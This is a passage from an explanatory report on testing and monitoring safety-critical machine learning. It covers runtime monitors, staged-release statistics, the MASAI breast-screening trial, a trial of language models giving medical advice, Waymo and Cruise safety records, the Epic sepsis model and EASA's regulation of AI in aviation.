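Measuring the share of a detector's misses that a monitor catches takes a lot of data. If the monitor catches all of 29 independent misses, its catch rate is at least 90% with 95% confidence. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 1,000 would have to be tested on about 29,000 pedestrians to produce 29 misses. Engineers could collect misses faster by testing in difficult conditions and then weighting the results by how often those conditions occur in use.

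### How well current monitors perform

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three monitors on a network that finds runways in images from a landing aircraft. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the permitted range. The second checked whether each image's properties, such as brightness, were unusual compared with the training images. The third checked whether the network's internal values were unlike those from correct detections.

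On 2,212 synthetic images, the network made an error in 20.2%. These shares follow from the published results:

| Monitor | Errors caught | All images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Position and angle | 23% | 21% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Internal values | 20% | 11% |
| All three | 48% | 41% |

Rejecting 41% of images at random would catch about 41% of the errors, so the combination did only slightly better than chance. The error rate among the images it accepted was still 17.7%. The internal-values monitor caught about twice as many errors as random rejection would.

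The monitors were simple examples, and the network's output counted as correct only if it located the runway unusually precisely. The position monitor is also meant to reject images from outside the domain, even if the network happens to be right. Dario and colleagues still conclude that the monitors reject too many usable images for a safety-critical system.

Damaging the images changed the ranking. With heavy noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images. The image-properties monitor rejected all of them, while the internal-values monitor caught 6% of the errors. With one kind of moderate blur, the image-properties monitor caught only 16% of errors. Engineers therefore need to report the test conditions with any catch rate.

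### False alarms and fallback channels

The three monitors together rejected 31% of all images even though the network had handled them correctly. In a landing system, each of these rejections could interrupt the guidance or hand control to the pilot. Frequent interruptions may lead pilots to ignore the system or switch it off.

A false alarm from the emergency brake's monitor can be dangerous. The monitor can only veto detections, so it prevents some braking when nothing is there but can't find a missed pedestrian. If it wrongly rejects 5% of correct detections, the share of pedestrians for whom the car doesn't brake rises from 0.1% to about 5.1%. The monitor may correct the mistake by accepting a later image, but not if it rejects every image taken in the same low sun.

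A monitor meant to catch missed pedestrians has to trigger some other action. One option is a simpler fallback channel that brakes gently when the radar reports an obstacle but the camera's result is doubtful. Engineers can write this channel as conventional software and check it with the established methods. It should depend as little as possible on the parts that may have failed. If the fallback and the detector share a computer, for example, one power failure can stop both.

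The fallback must also be safe in the situation where it takes over. Gentle braking may be reasonable on an empty country road but dangerous with a lorry close behind. Engineers therefore test the whole sequence on the final hardware, from the fault through the monitor's alarm to the car's response. If the monitor needs half a second to raise an alarm, a car at 70 km/h travels almost 10 metres before the fallback begins to brake.

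## Trials with users and staged release

Engineers can run all the tests described so far without the system's users. But users can make a good component useless or even dangerous by ignoring it, trusting it too much, or changing how they work because of it.

Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can still brake, which assumes that the driver is watching the road. Suppose drivers without the emergency brake fail to react to 10 pedestrians in a million, and the brake saves nine of them. If drivers come to rely on the brake and fail to react to 50 in a million, it saves 45, but the cars hit five people instead of one. If they fail to react to more than 100 in a million, people would be safer without the brake. Testing the detector alone would not reveal this change in drivers' behavior.

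Evaluators can study such effects in stages that expose people to more and more of the system's errors:

| Stage | What happens to the output | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Silent operation | The system records it, and nobody acts on it | How people respond to it |
| Supervised use | It takes effect, but a trained person can overrule it | How ordinary users would cope |
| Randomised trial | It takes effect for a group chosen by chance | Rare harms, other places, later versions |
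| Limited release | It takes effect for a few ordinary users | Harms too rare to appear among so few |

### Silent and supervised operation

In silent operation, also called shadow mode, the emergency braking system runs in ordinary cars and records when it would have braked, but it isn't connected to the brakes. A hundred cars that each drive 15,000 km a year would supply, in one year, the 1.5 million km needed to check the rate of ghost braking.

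Silent operation also makes some errors easier to judge. If the system would have braked, but the driver carries on normally without hitting anyone, the recording shows that braking was unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad describe a US field study of connected cars that recorded vehicle data ten times a second with synchronised video. Analysts used these records to identify valid, false and missed alerts.

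In medicine, a silent trial may not reveal whether the model was right. If the model marks a cancer that the radiologists overlooked, nobody calls the patient back, and the cancer may not be found until she has symptoms. The ScreenTrustCAD study, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, avoided this problem. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the model's result, but a high score from the model sent the scan to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected it. This procedure worked better than the usual double reading, but the study didn't show how radiologists read a scan when they know the model's score.

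In supervised use, a trained person such as a safety driver can overrule the system, so the results describe the system and its supervisor together. A car that drives 100,000 km without a crash while a professional watches the road provides weak evidence that it would be safe with a customer who is looking at a phone.

### The MASAI breast-screening trial

Random assignment makes the groups in a trial alike except for chance differences, so researchers can attribute a large enough difference in results to the system. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI assistance for clinicians, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, which both have randomised trials.

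*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), which randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard group, two radiologists read each examination. In the other group, a commercial neural network called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, radiologists were instructed to call the woman back for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

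The radiologists could see Transpara's score from the start, but its marks around suspicious spots stayed hidden until they had finished their own reading. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read. The software failed on 342 examinations. The women affected received standard reading, but the researchers still counted them in the Transpara group, so the results include the effect of these failures.

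The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The table combines results from both papers. Its interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

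| | With Transpara | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Called back but no cancer found | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With Transpara, radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and called back almost no additional women without cancer.

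The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. The researchers planned to show that Transpara did not raise the rate of these cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, which meets that target. Lund University announced "Fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the count, but the difference could be due to chance.

Radiologists using Transpara found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may explain part of this gap. Some of the additional cancers would probably have caused symptoms years later, and finding those early is the purpose of screening. Others might never have caused symptoms, in which case treatment would only harm the women. The additional invasive cancers were mostly small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Detection of the lowest grade of in situ cancers, which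 have not invaded nearby tissue, did not increase, and this is some evidence against widespread overdiagnosis. The next screening round should help settle the question, because if Transpara mainly found cancers earlier, fewer should remain in that group.

The trial used one manufacturer's scanners, and most of its 16 radiologists were very experienced. At least one radiologist read every examination, so the results don't support leaving any to software alone. The trial also tested only version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. Under MASAI's rules, two radiologists would therefore read more of these cancers, so the update probably helps.

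### Medical advice from language models

A trial published in February 2026 had a much worse result. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name possible underlying conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

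When given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as theirs. People chose the right course of action only about 43% of the time, and using the models made no significant difference.

Much of the loss happened during the conversations. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of them, often because users left out symptoms. Of 30 sampled conversations, 16 began with incomplete information. Even when a model did mention the right condition, many users didn't include it in their answer. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

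Tests without real users would not have predicted this. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same topics were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help. Simulated users, played by a language model, did better than the real participants, and their results were only weakly related to the participants' results.

All three models are old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But more medical knowledge would not have helped much, because the models already named a relevant condition almost every time they had the full description. The participants were also imagining their symptoms, and real patients might describe theirs more completely.

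### How well people catch errors

Developers often argue that a system is safe because a person checks its output. The trial by Bean and colleagues gives some evidence on how well members of the public do this. On average, 34.0% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with 38.7% of those in participants' final answers, so participants were only slightly better at picking out correct suggestions than if they had chosen at random.

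Experts can instead trust an AI system too little. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, and another in which a language model only slightly improved doctors' diagnoses. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors who used it, so the doctors must have lost more by rejecting correct outputs than they gained by correcting wrong ones.

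These averages don't show how often experts follow a wrong output. To measure that, researchers can include some deliberately wrong outputs among correct ones and compare the experts' decisions with those of colleagues who see no output. They can test explanations or training in the same way, but they have to report the results for correct and wrong outputs separately. Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 cases, with these invented results:

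| | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 80 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 85 of 100 |
| With explanations | 88 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 90 of 100 |

Explanations improve the average here, but the experts catch fewer of the model's errors because they trust it more in general. If the model later becomes less accurate, the experts will be less likely to notice.

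MASAI's rule of hiding the marks until the end of the reading was a sensible precaution against this kind of over-reliance. But no group saw the marks from the start, so the trial can't show how much the rule helped.

Users' over-reliance on a model can greatly weaken a safety argument. Suppose a model misses 10% of cancers and a radiologist working alone misses 20%. If their errors are independent, together they miss 2%. If the radiologist instead accepts half of the model's misses without checking them properly, and examines the rest as usual, the combined miss rate is 6% (0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2)). The rate is higher still if the model and the radiologist tend to miss the same cancers.

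A claim that a human in the loop makes a system safe needs evidence of how often that person catches the system's errors. Trials should measure this with the people who will do the job, at their normal workload, and with errors about as rare as in real use. A human check cannot help with hazards that leave no time to react, such as ghost braking.

### Widening a release in stages

After these trials, a manufacturer can release the system to a few users and add more as long as nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how fast the manufacturer can add users. They ask how likely the system is to get through the next period without a harmful event, given that it has had none so far, instead of trying to show that its long-run accident rate is low enough.

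The method is a form of conservative Bayesian inference:

1. Before release, the assessor states her confidence *P* that the system has no dangerous fault. She assumes nothing about how often a fault would cause harm if there is one.
2. She calls *x* the probability that a faulty system would have operated this long without harm. The probability that it also gets through a further period *k* times as long is then *x*^*k*.
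3. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the next period is free of harm:

> (*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*^(*k*+1)) / (*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*)

4. She uses the value of *x* that makes this probability lowest.

If *P* is 90% and the next period is five times as long as the operation so far, the worst value of *x* is about 0.69, and the formula gives a 94% chance of no harm in the next period. A fault that frequent had a 69% chance of causing no harm so far, but has only a 16% chance of causing none throughout the next period. A more frequent fault would probably have caused harm already, and a rarer one would be less likely to cause harm in the next period.

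The table shows the initial confidence that Bishop and colleagues require for different steps.

| Length of next period, relative to operation so far | *P* for a 90% chance of no harm | *P* for 95% | *P* for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| Equal | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 times | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 times | 89% | 95% | 99% |

Safe operation provides the most evidence about the next stage of a release when that stage is short, and almost none when it is 100 times as long as the operation so far.

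A growing fleet uses up the permitted operating time faster. In one example, five vehicles operate safely for 24 months, or 120 vehicle-months. With an initial confidence of 92%, this supports 95% confidence in another 600 vehicle-months. The same five vehicles would take ten years to use up that time, but a fleet growing by ten vehicles a month would use it up in about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year extends the shortest such period to 15.4 months.

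Nobody can be 92% confident that a complex neural network has no dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues consider such confidence plausible only for simple safety monitors in controlled places such as mines. For cars on public roads, they replace the claim that there is no fault with a claim that the accident rate is so low that it hardly matters during the early stages. In their example, the assessor is 80% confident that the rate is at most one accident per 100 million km, and wants a 90% chance of no accident in each stage. Each stage can then include up to three times as much driving as all earlier stages combined. One car drives for a month, then three cars drive for a month, then nine cars drive for a month. After those 13 vehicle-months, the nine cars can drive for another 4.3 months.

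At 10,000 km per car per month, that last stage covers 390,000 km. Cars with ten times the assumed accident rate would still have a 96% chance of completing it without an accident. Early stages therefore reveal only severe faults, and they limit harm mainly because the cars drive so little.

In the basic method, a single harmful event reduces confidence to zero. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on, when even one accident would be a strong warning, but the method no longer works once a fleet is so large that some accidents are inevitable. The method also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) examines what happens when a car moves to a new area. In its example, the new area has fewer difficult scenarios, yet 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old area count as only about 120 in the new one.

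### Who bears the early risk

One objection to staged release is that it uses the public as test subjects. Strigini (2025) uses a new type of airliner to illustrate how large the early risk can be. Suppose 90% of newly certified types have at most one accident in 10 million flights, but the other 10% have one in 100 flights. A passenger on an early flight then accepts a risk of up to about 1 in 1,000, almost all of it from the possibility that the certification was wrong. Later passengers benefit from the evidence gained on early flights.

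Defenders of staged release can reply that nobody can remove this risk before release. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases in which earlier safety assessments were badly wrong. Releasing a system to everyone at once exposes far more people to such a mistake. Suppose an undetected fault in the emergency brake injures someone once per million km. If 100 cars have the brake and each travels 15,000 km a year, the first injury would occur after about eight months on average. If a million cars have it, about 41 people would be injured every day until the manufacturer disabled it.

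This is a good argument for keeping the first stages small, but it leaves open who should take part in them. The 172 women who declined to join MASAI had a choice that pedestrians in the first town to get the emergency brake do not have, and some of those pedestrians will never own a car. Whoever authorises the release accepts the risk on their behalf, and should first require the silent and supervised tests that could find the same faults with less danger to them.

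## Safety records of systems in use

The safety record of a system in use shows whether the evidence gathered before release predicted what happened afterwards. It covers real roads and patients, so nobody has to prove that a simulator or test set resembles them. But it depends on who reports what, how much people use the system and which version they use.

The most detailed public record belongs to Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet that runs driverless taxis in several US cities.

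### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

A crash rate means little without a benchmark, which here is the rate at which human drivers would crash over the same distance. Waymo's researchers built one for Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Waymo describes the main steps:

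1. Take police-reported crashes and miles driven from the counties where Waymo operates. Include only passenger vehicles, and leave out freeways.
2. Give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because crash rates are higher in dense areas.
3. Count crashed vehicles, not crashes. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. A company records every crash that one of its cars is in, so dividing the number of crashes by all miles driven would make a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers look almost 80% worse.
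4. Correct for crashes that people don't report. Police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes, so the researchers count every 68 reported ones as 100. They make no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, because nobody has a good estimate for airbags and few serious crashes go unreported.

Waymo's crash rate was significantly lower than that of human drivers for all three outcomes studied: any reported injury, an airbag deployment, and a suspected serious injury or death. When it announced the study, Waymo reported an 85% reduction for the most severe outcome. Among 11 types of crash, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes fell by 96% (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). No type was significantly more common than with human drivers.

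Quartz reported a 94% reduction in crashes with serious or fatal injuries over more than 220 million miles to March 2026. On 24 September, Waymo (2026) announced a newer release covering 271.3 million miles to the end of June. The first three rows below are derived from the percentages and differences published in that release.

| Crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
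| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury, between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The 95% reduction is based on only three crashes. If the human crash rate is exactly right, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%. The reduction in rear-end crashes is smaller, probably because careful driving can prevent a car from hitting the one ahead but does less to prevent it from being hit from behind.

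### Objections to the comparison

Critics point out that much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a more independent check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. The three researchers read the crash reports that companies must file with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. At least two of the three had to agree. They compared Waymo's rate of such crashes on ordinary streets from 2021 to 2024 with that of human drivers in the same urban areas.

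| Area | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The Austin figure is based on only two Waymo crashes. Waymo supplied the mileage and the crash reports but did not make the judgements about them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of using mileage, and its results point in the same direction as Waymo's.

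The choice of benchmark has a large effect in San Francisco. Waymo estimates that human drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculate 1.27. Without Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, its figure would be about 4.6. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from location, because Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area and Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive. Waymo's approach is better for estimating what happens when its cars replace human drivers on those streets. But Teoh and colleagues' count of Waymo's injury crashes is 76% below even their lower benchmark, so the two analyses differ only on the size of the benefit.

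Another objection is that average human driving is a low standard, because it includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues accept the average as a legitimate baseline but say that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on current traffic, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It also cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than the newest human-driven cars, though this comparison accounts only for better vehicles and not for better drivers.

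Waymo's cars also often travel empty, so there are fewer people to injure. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the crashes Teoh and colleagues studied, 31 had nobody inside. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen by the same 82% as injury crashes. Empty seats therefore can't explain the fall in airbag crashes.

Analysts cited by Quartz note that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped. The comparison with human drivers is fair in this respect, because the human crashes come from the same areas, but it is not evidence of how safe the cars would be elsewhere. It includes hardly any driving in snow and none on freeways. IIHS president David Harkey therefore describes the cars as safer "on a limited scale" in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

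### What the mileage shows about deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. Human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' data were in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would be in roughly six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

Waymo had three crashes with a serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal. A fleet with the average human rate of fatal crashes would have three or fewer about 15% of the time, so a count of three would not rule out chance. It would have at most one about 1.7% of the time, so that result would be much stronger evidence that Waymo's rate is lower.

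Even this may overstate Waymo's safety, because almost half of its crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, and slower crashes kill fewer people. If human drivers would be expected to have only three fatal crashes on Waymo's routes, an equally safe system would have none 5% of the time by chance.

Waymo's mileage is now close to the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed, but their figure assumes that the cars stay the same over that distance. Waymo also cites a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results support the expectation that the cars will prevent deaths only to the extent that the simulation is realistic.

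### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. An engineering firm that Cruise hired found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact.

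Pulling over is a fallback meant to get a damaged car out of traffic. Cruise's scenario tests evidently did not show that this fallback was safe after every kind of collision, including one that left a person under the car. Testing the pedestrian detector more thoroughly might not have prevented the additional injuries, because they came from what the car did after the impact.

Road mileage was unlikely to reveal the fault in time. Cruise estimated in its recall report that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, but its cars had driven only about 5 million miles without a driver. Cruise stopped driverless operation in late October and recalled 950 cars in November. General Motors ended the robotaxi programme the following year.

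### Waymo and school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. Waymo's cars do this, but they also have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users will do. The new software sometimes classified a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove on while children could still be crossing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) notes that the feature predated the change but caused this behaviour only after it.

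In this case, Waymo had not adequately tested the new release as a whole. Testing the new prediction method on its own could have shown that it was more accurate without revealing how an older feature would respond to it. The miles driven before the release could not have revealed the fault either, because the earlier software did not have it.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers wrote a correction, validated it and installed it on every affected car by 17 November. Waymo then issued a recall for 3,067 vehicles to formally report the software update it had already made. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

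In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the school district in Austin documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta documented six. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then continued while a student was crossing.

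At least one later incident had a different cause. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus on 12 January and prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past. Tests of the software could not have caught that mistake, and Waymo would have needed trials measuring how often assistants give wrong answers under working conditions.

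Five human drivers passed the same bus during the same stop, so Waymo's behaviour might look ordinary compared with theirs. But a child in the road would be in danger whether a person or Waymo's software was driving the passing car.

### Closed lanes, floods and police signals

Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June 2026 after some of its cars entered closed freeway work zones. According to Neowin's *Waymo recalls self driving software after cars enter closed freeway work zones*, cars drove past signs for closed ramps in six events in Phoenix in April, and seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco on 18 May. All of Waymo's driverless cars had new software by 29 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

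*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. None of the 11 incidents caused a collision or injury. California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

These failures point to gaps in scenario coverage. Road workers can close a lane with many arrangements of signs, cones and vehicles, so a correction that handles the arrangements seen so far may fail on a new one. The second recall that day concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals, a fault Waymo could not yet remedy. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an earlier recall of cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads.

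Waymo's crash comparison leaves out freeways and doesn't count incidents in which a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone. A low crash rate is good evidence about how a system handles the common causes of crashes, but regulators also need records of dangerous behaviour that happened to cause no harm.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a large US supplier of hospital record systems, offered hospitals a model that scores each patient's risk of developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals used the model before outsiders had published a thorough evaluation.

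*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) evaluated Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, including 2,552 with sepsis. Epic had reported that the model would rank a patient with sepsis above one without it 76% to 83% of the time. In Michigan, it did so 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

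| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gave an alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |

The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. It flagged just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received prompt antibiotics.

Epic's own testing did not predict how its sepsis model would perform at another hospital and with a different definition of sepsis. External validation before release could have exposed the problem without putting patients at risk, because Wong and colleagues needed only existing records. Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own data, so these figures describe the earlier version.

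### Recalls of medical devices

Two studies from 2025 counted recalls among AI devices that the FDA had authorised. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and colleagues) found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices. The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin and colleagues) found 113 recalls affecting 40 of 691 devices, mostly because of software problems.

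Lee and colleagues also found that recalls were more common among devices without reported clinical validation (tests on patient data). Manufacturers bring most AI devices to the US market by showing that each is substantially equivalent to an existing device, often without a clinical trial. The early recalls suggest that some faults were there from the start and that better validation might have found them.

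The link between missing validation and recalls doesn't prove that one caused the other. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Their devices may be worse, but they may also be used in more hospitals, where more people can notice the faults that lead to recalls.

### Where the records fall short

Someone has to notice a failure before anyone can report it. Doctors who receive no sepsis alert don't know that the model has missed a patient. Austin's school district could document violations because its buses have stop-arm cameras, and a district without cameras would probably have recorded fewer.

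Companies' reports may be incomplete. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian, and it later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, and companies had blacked out parts of nearly all the descriptions. The researchers expect reading the records this way to become unworkable as fleets grow. In June 2025, NHTSA raised the amount of damage that makes a crash reportable, so later totals aren't directly comparable with earlier ones.

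Even with a complete count of failures, evaluators can't calculate a failure rate unless they know how much the system was used. Suppose drivers report 40 ghost brakings by the emergency brake in a year. If the cars drove 20 million km, that is one per 500,000 km, the limit used earlier. If the cars drove only 10 million km and drivers reported only half of the ghost brakings, the true rate is four times as high.

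US companies don't have to publish the mileage of their driverless cars. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) therefore estimates total US mileage from Waymo's announcements and two figures for its market share, 49% and 68%. Waymo's cars had driven about 170 million miles by the end of 2025, so the total would be about 350 million miles if its share is 49%, or 250 million if it is 68%. The 68% figure is Waymo's share of accident reports, which equals its share of miles only if all companies have the same number of accidents per mile.

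Software changes make old records less relevant. Waymo combines the results of many versions and argues that separating them by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. Combining them is reasonable for measuring the overall effect, but it can hide a bad release. If one version doubled the crash rate during 5% of the miles, the combined rate would rise by only 5%. Manufacturers can look for sudden changes after each release, as Waymo did with school buses, but they will usually have to rely on events more common than crashes.

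Records of use also become available after people have been exposed to the risk, so requirements to monitor a system after release can supplement testing but not replace it. Waymo took eight weeks from the first known school-bus incident to finish installing its first correction, and its cars kept carrying passengers past schools during that time.

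## What standards and regulators require

Regulators decide how much of this evidence a manufacturer has to produce. Laws bind everyone they cover, while standards, which industry experts write together, are voluntary unless a law, an authority or a customer demands them. Guidance describes the evidence an authority expects to accept. An applicant can offer other evidence but has to persuade the authority that it is as good.

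Aviation has the most detailed documents on machine learning, though few are binding yet. Most of the documents for cars are voluntary standards. The EU has a law that covers many sectors, but its main duties do not apply yet. Hardly any of these documents set a minimum accuracy for machine learning components.

### Aviation in Europe

EASA published its first proposal for rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), public comments closed in March 2026 and EASA had not yet published its replies in September. The proposal contains general requirements. A second proposal, which Unmanned Airspace reported was planned for 2026, is meant to connect them to the existing rules for aircraft, air traffic control and other areas. Until then, applicants agree special conditions with EASA for each project.

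The proposal would require organisations to define each system's operational domain and show that their data represent it. They would also have to keep training and test data independent, measure performance in service and keep records for investigators. In *Navigating the Runway*, from the trade publisher Halldale, EASA says the proposal deliberately limits how critical an AI system's function may be at first. The proposal also rules out systems that keep learning in operation.

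EASA grades AI systems by how much they do without people. Level 1 systems assist a person, level 2 systems act under human oversight, and level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention. This grade is separate from the assurance level. For example, the cruising-altitude adviser from Collins Aerospace is a level 1 system because it only assists the pilot, and its assurance level is D.

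EASA publishes its guidance on learning systems as a series of concept papers. The latest, Proposed Issue 03, came out in June and was open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). It adds level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. It is still a draft, so nobody can yet rely on it to get a level 3 system approved.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers and that systems whose workings nobody can follow are unsuitable. EASA is less strict about who decides, but in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities it wrote that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" (EASA, 2026). It suggested asking whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal situations. The trial of medical advice described earlier gives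 a reason to ask, since people in it picked out a model's correct suggestions little better than chance.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to detailed design, then up the right side, testing each level against the requirements written for it. EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company developing neural networks for aircraft, added a second V in a report of March 2020. The result looks like a W. For a pedestrian detector, it would go like this:

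1. Engineers write requirements for the machine learning component, including its operational design domain and the performance it needs.
2. They collect, label and divide the data, and check the data against quality requirements of their own.
3. They choose a design and train the model.
4. They test the trained model on data they have kept apart. This is the middle peak of the W.
5. They convert the model for the car's computer and build the software around it, using the established software and hardware standards.
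6. They check that the built model still behaves like the trained one, then test the whole system against its requirements.

Testing at the middle peak helps engineers locate faults. If the detector passes in step 4 and fails in step 6, the cause is probably the conversion or the integration, and retraining would not be the right fix.

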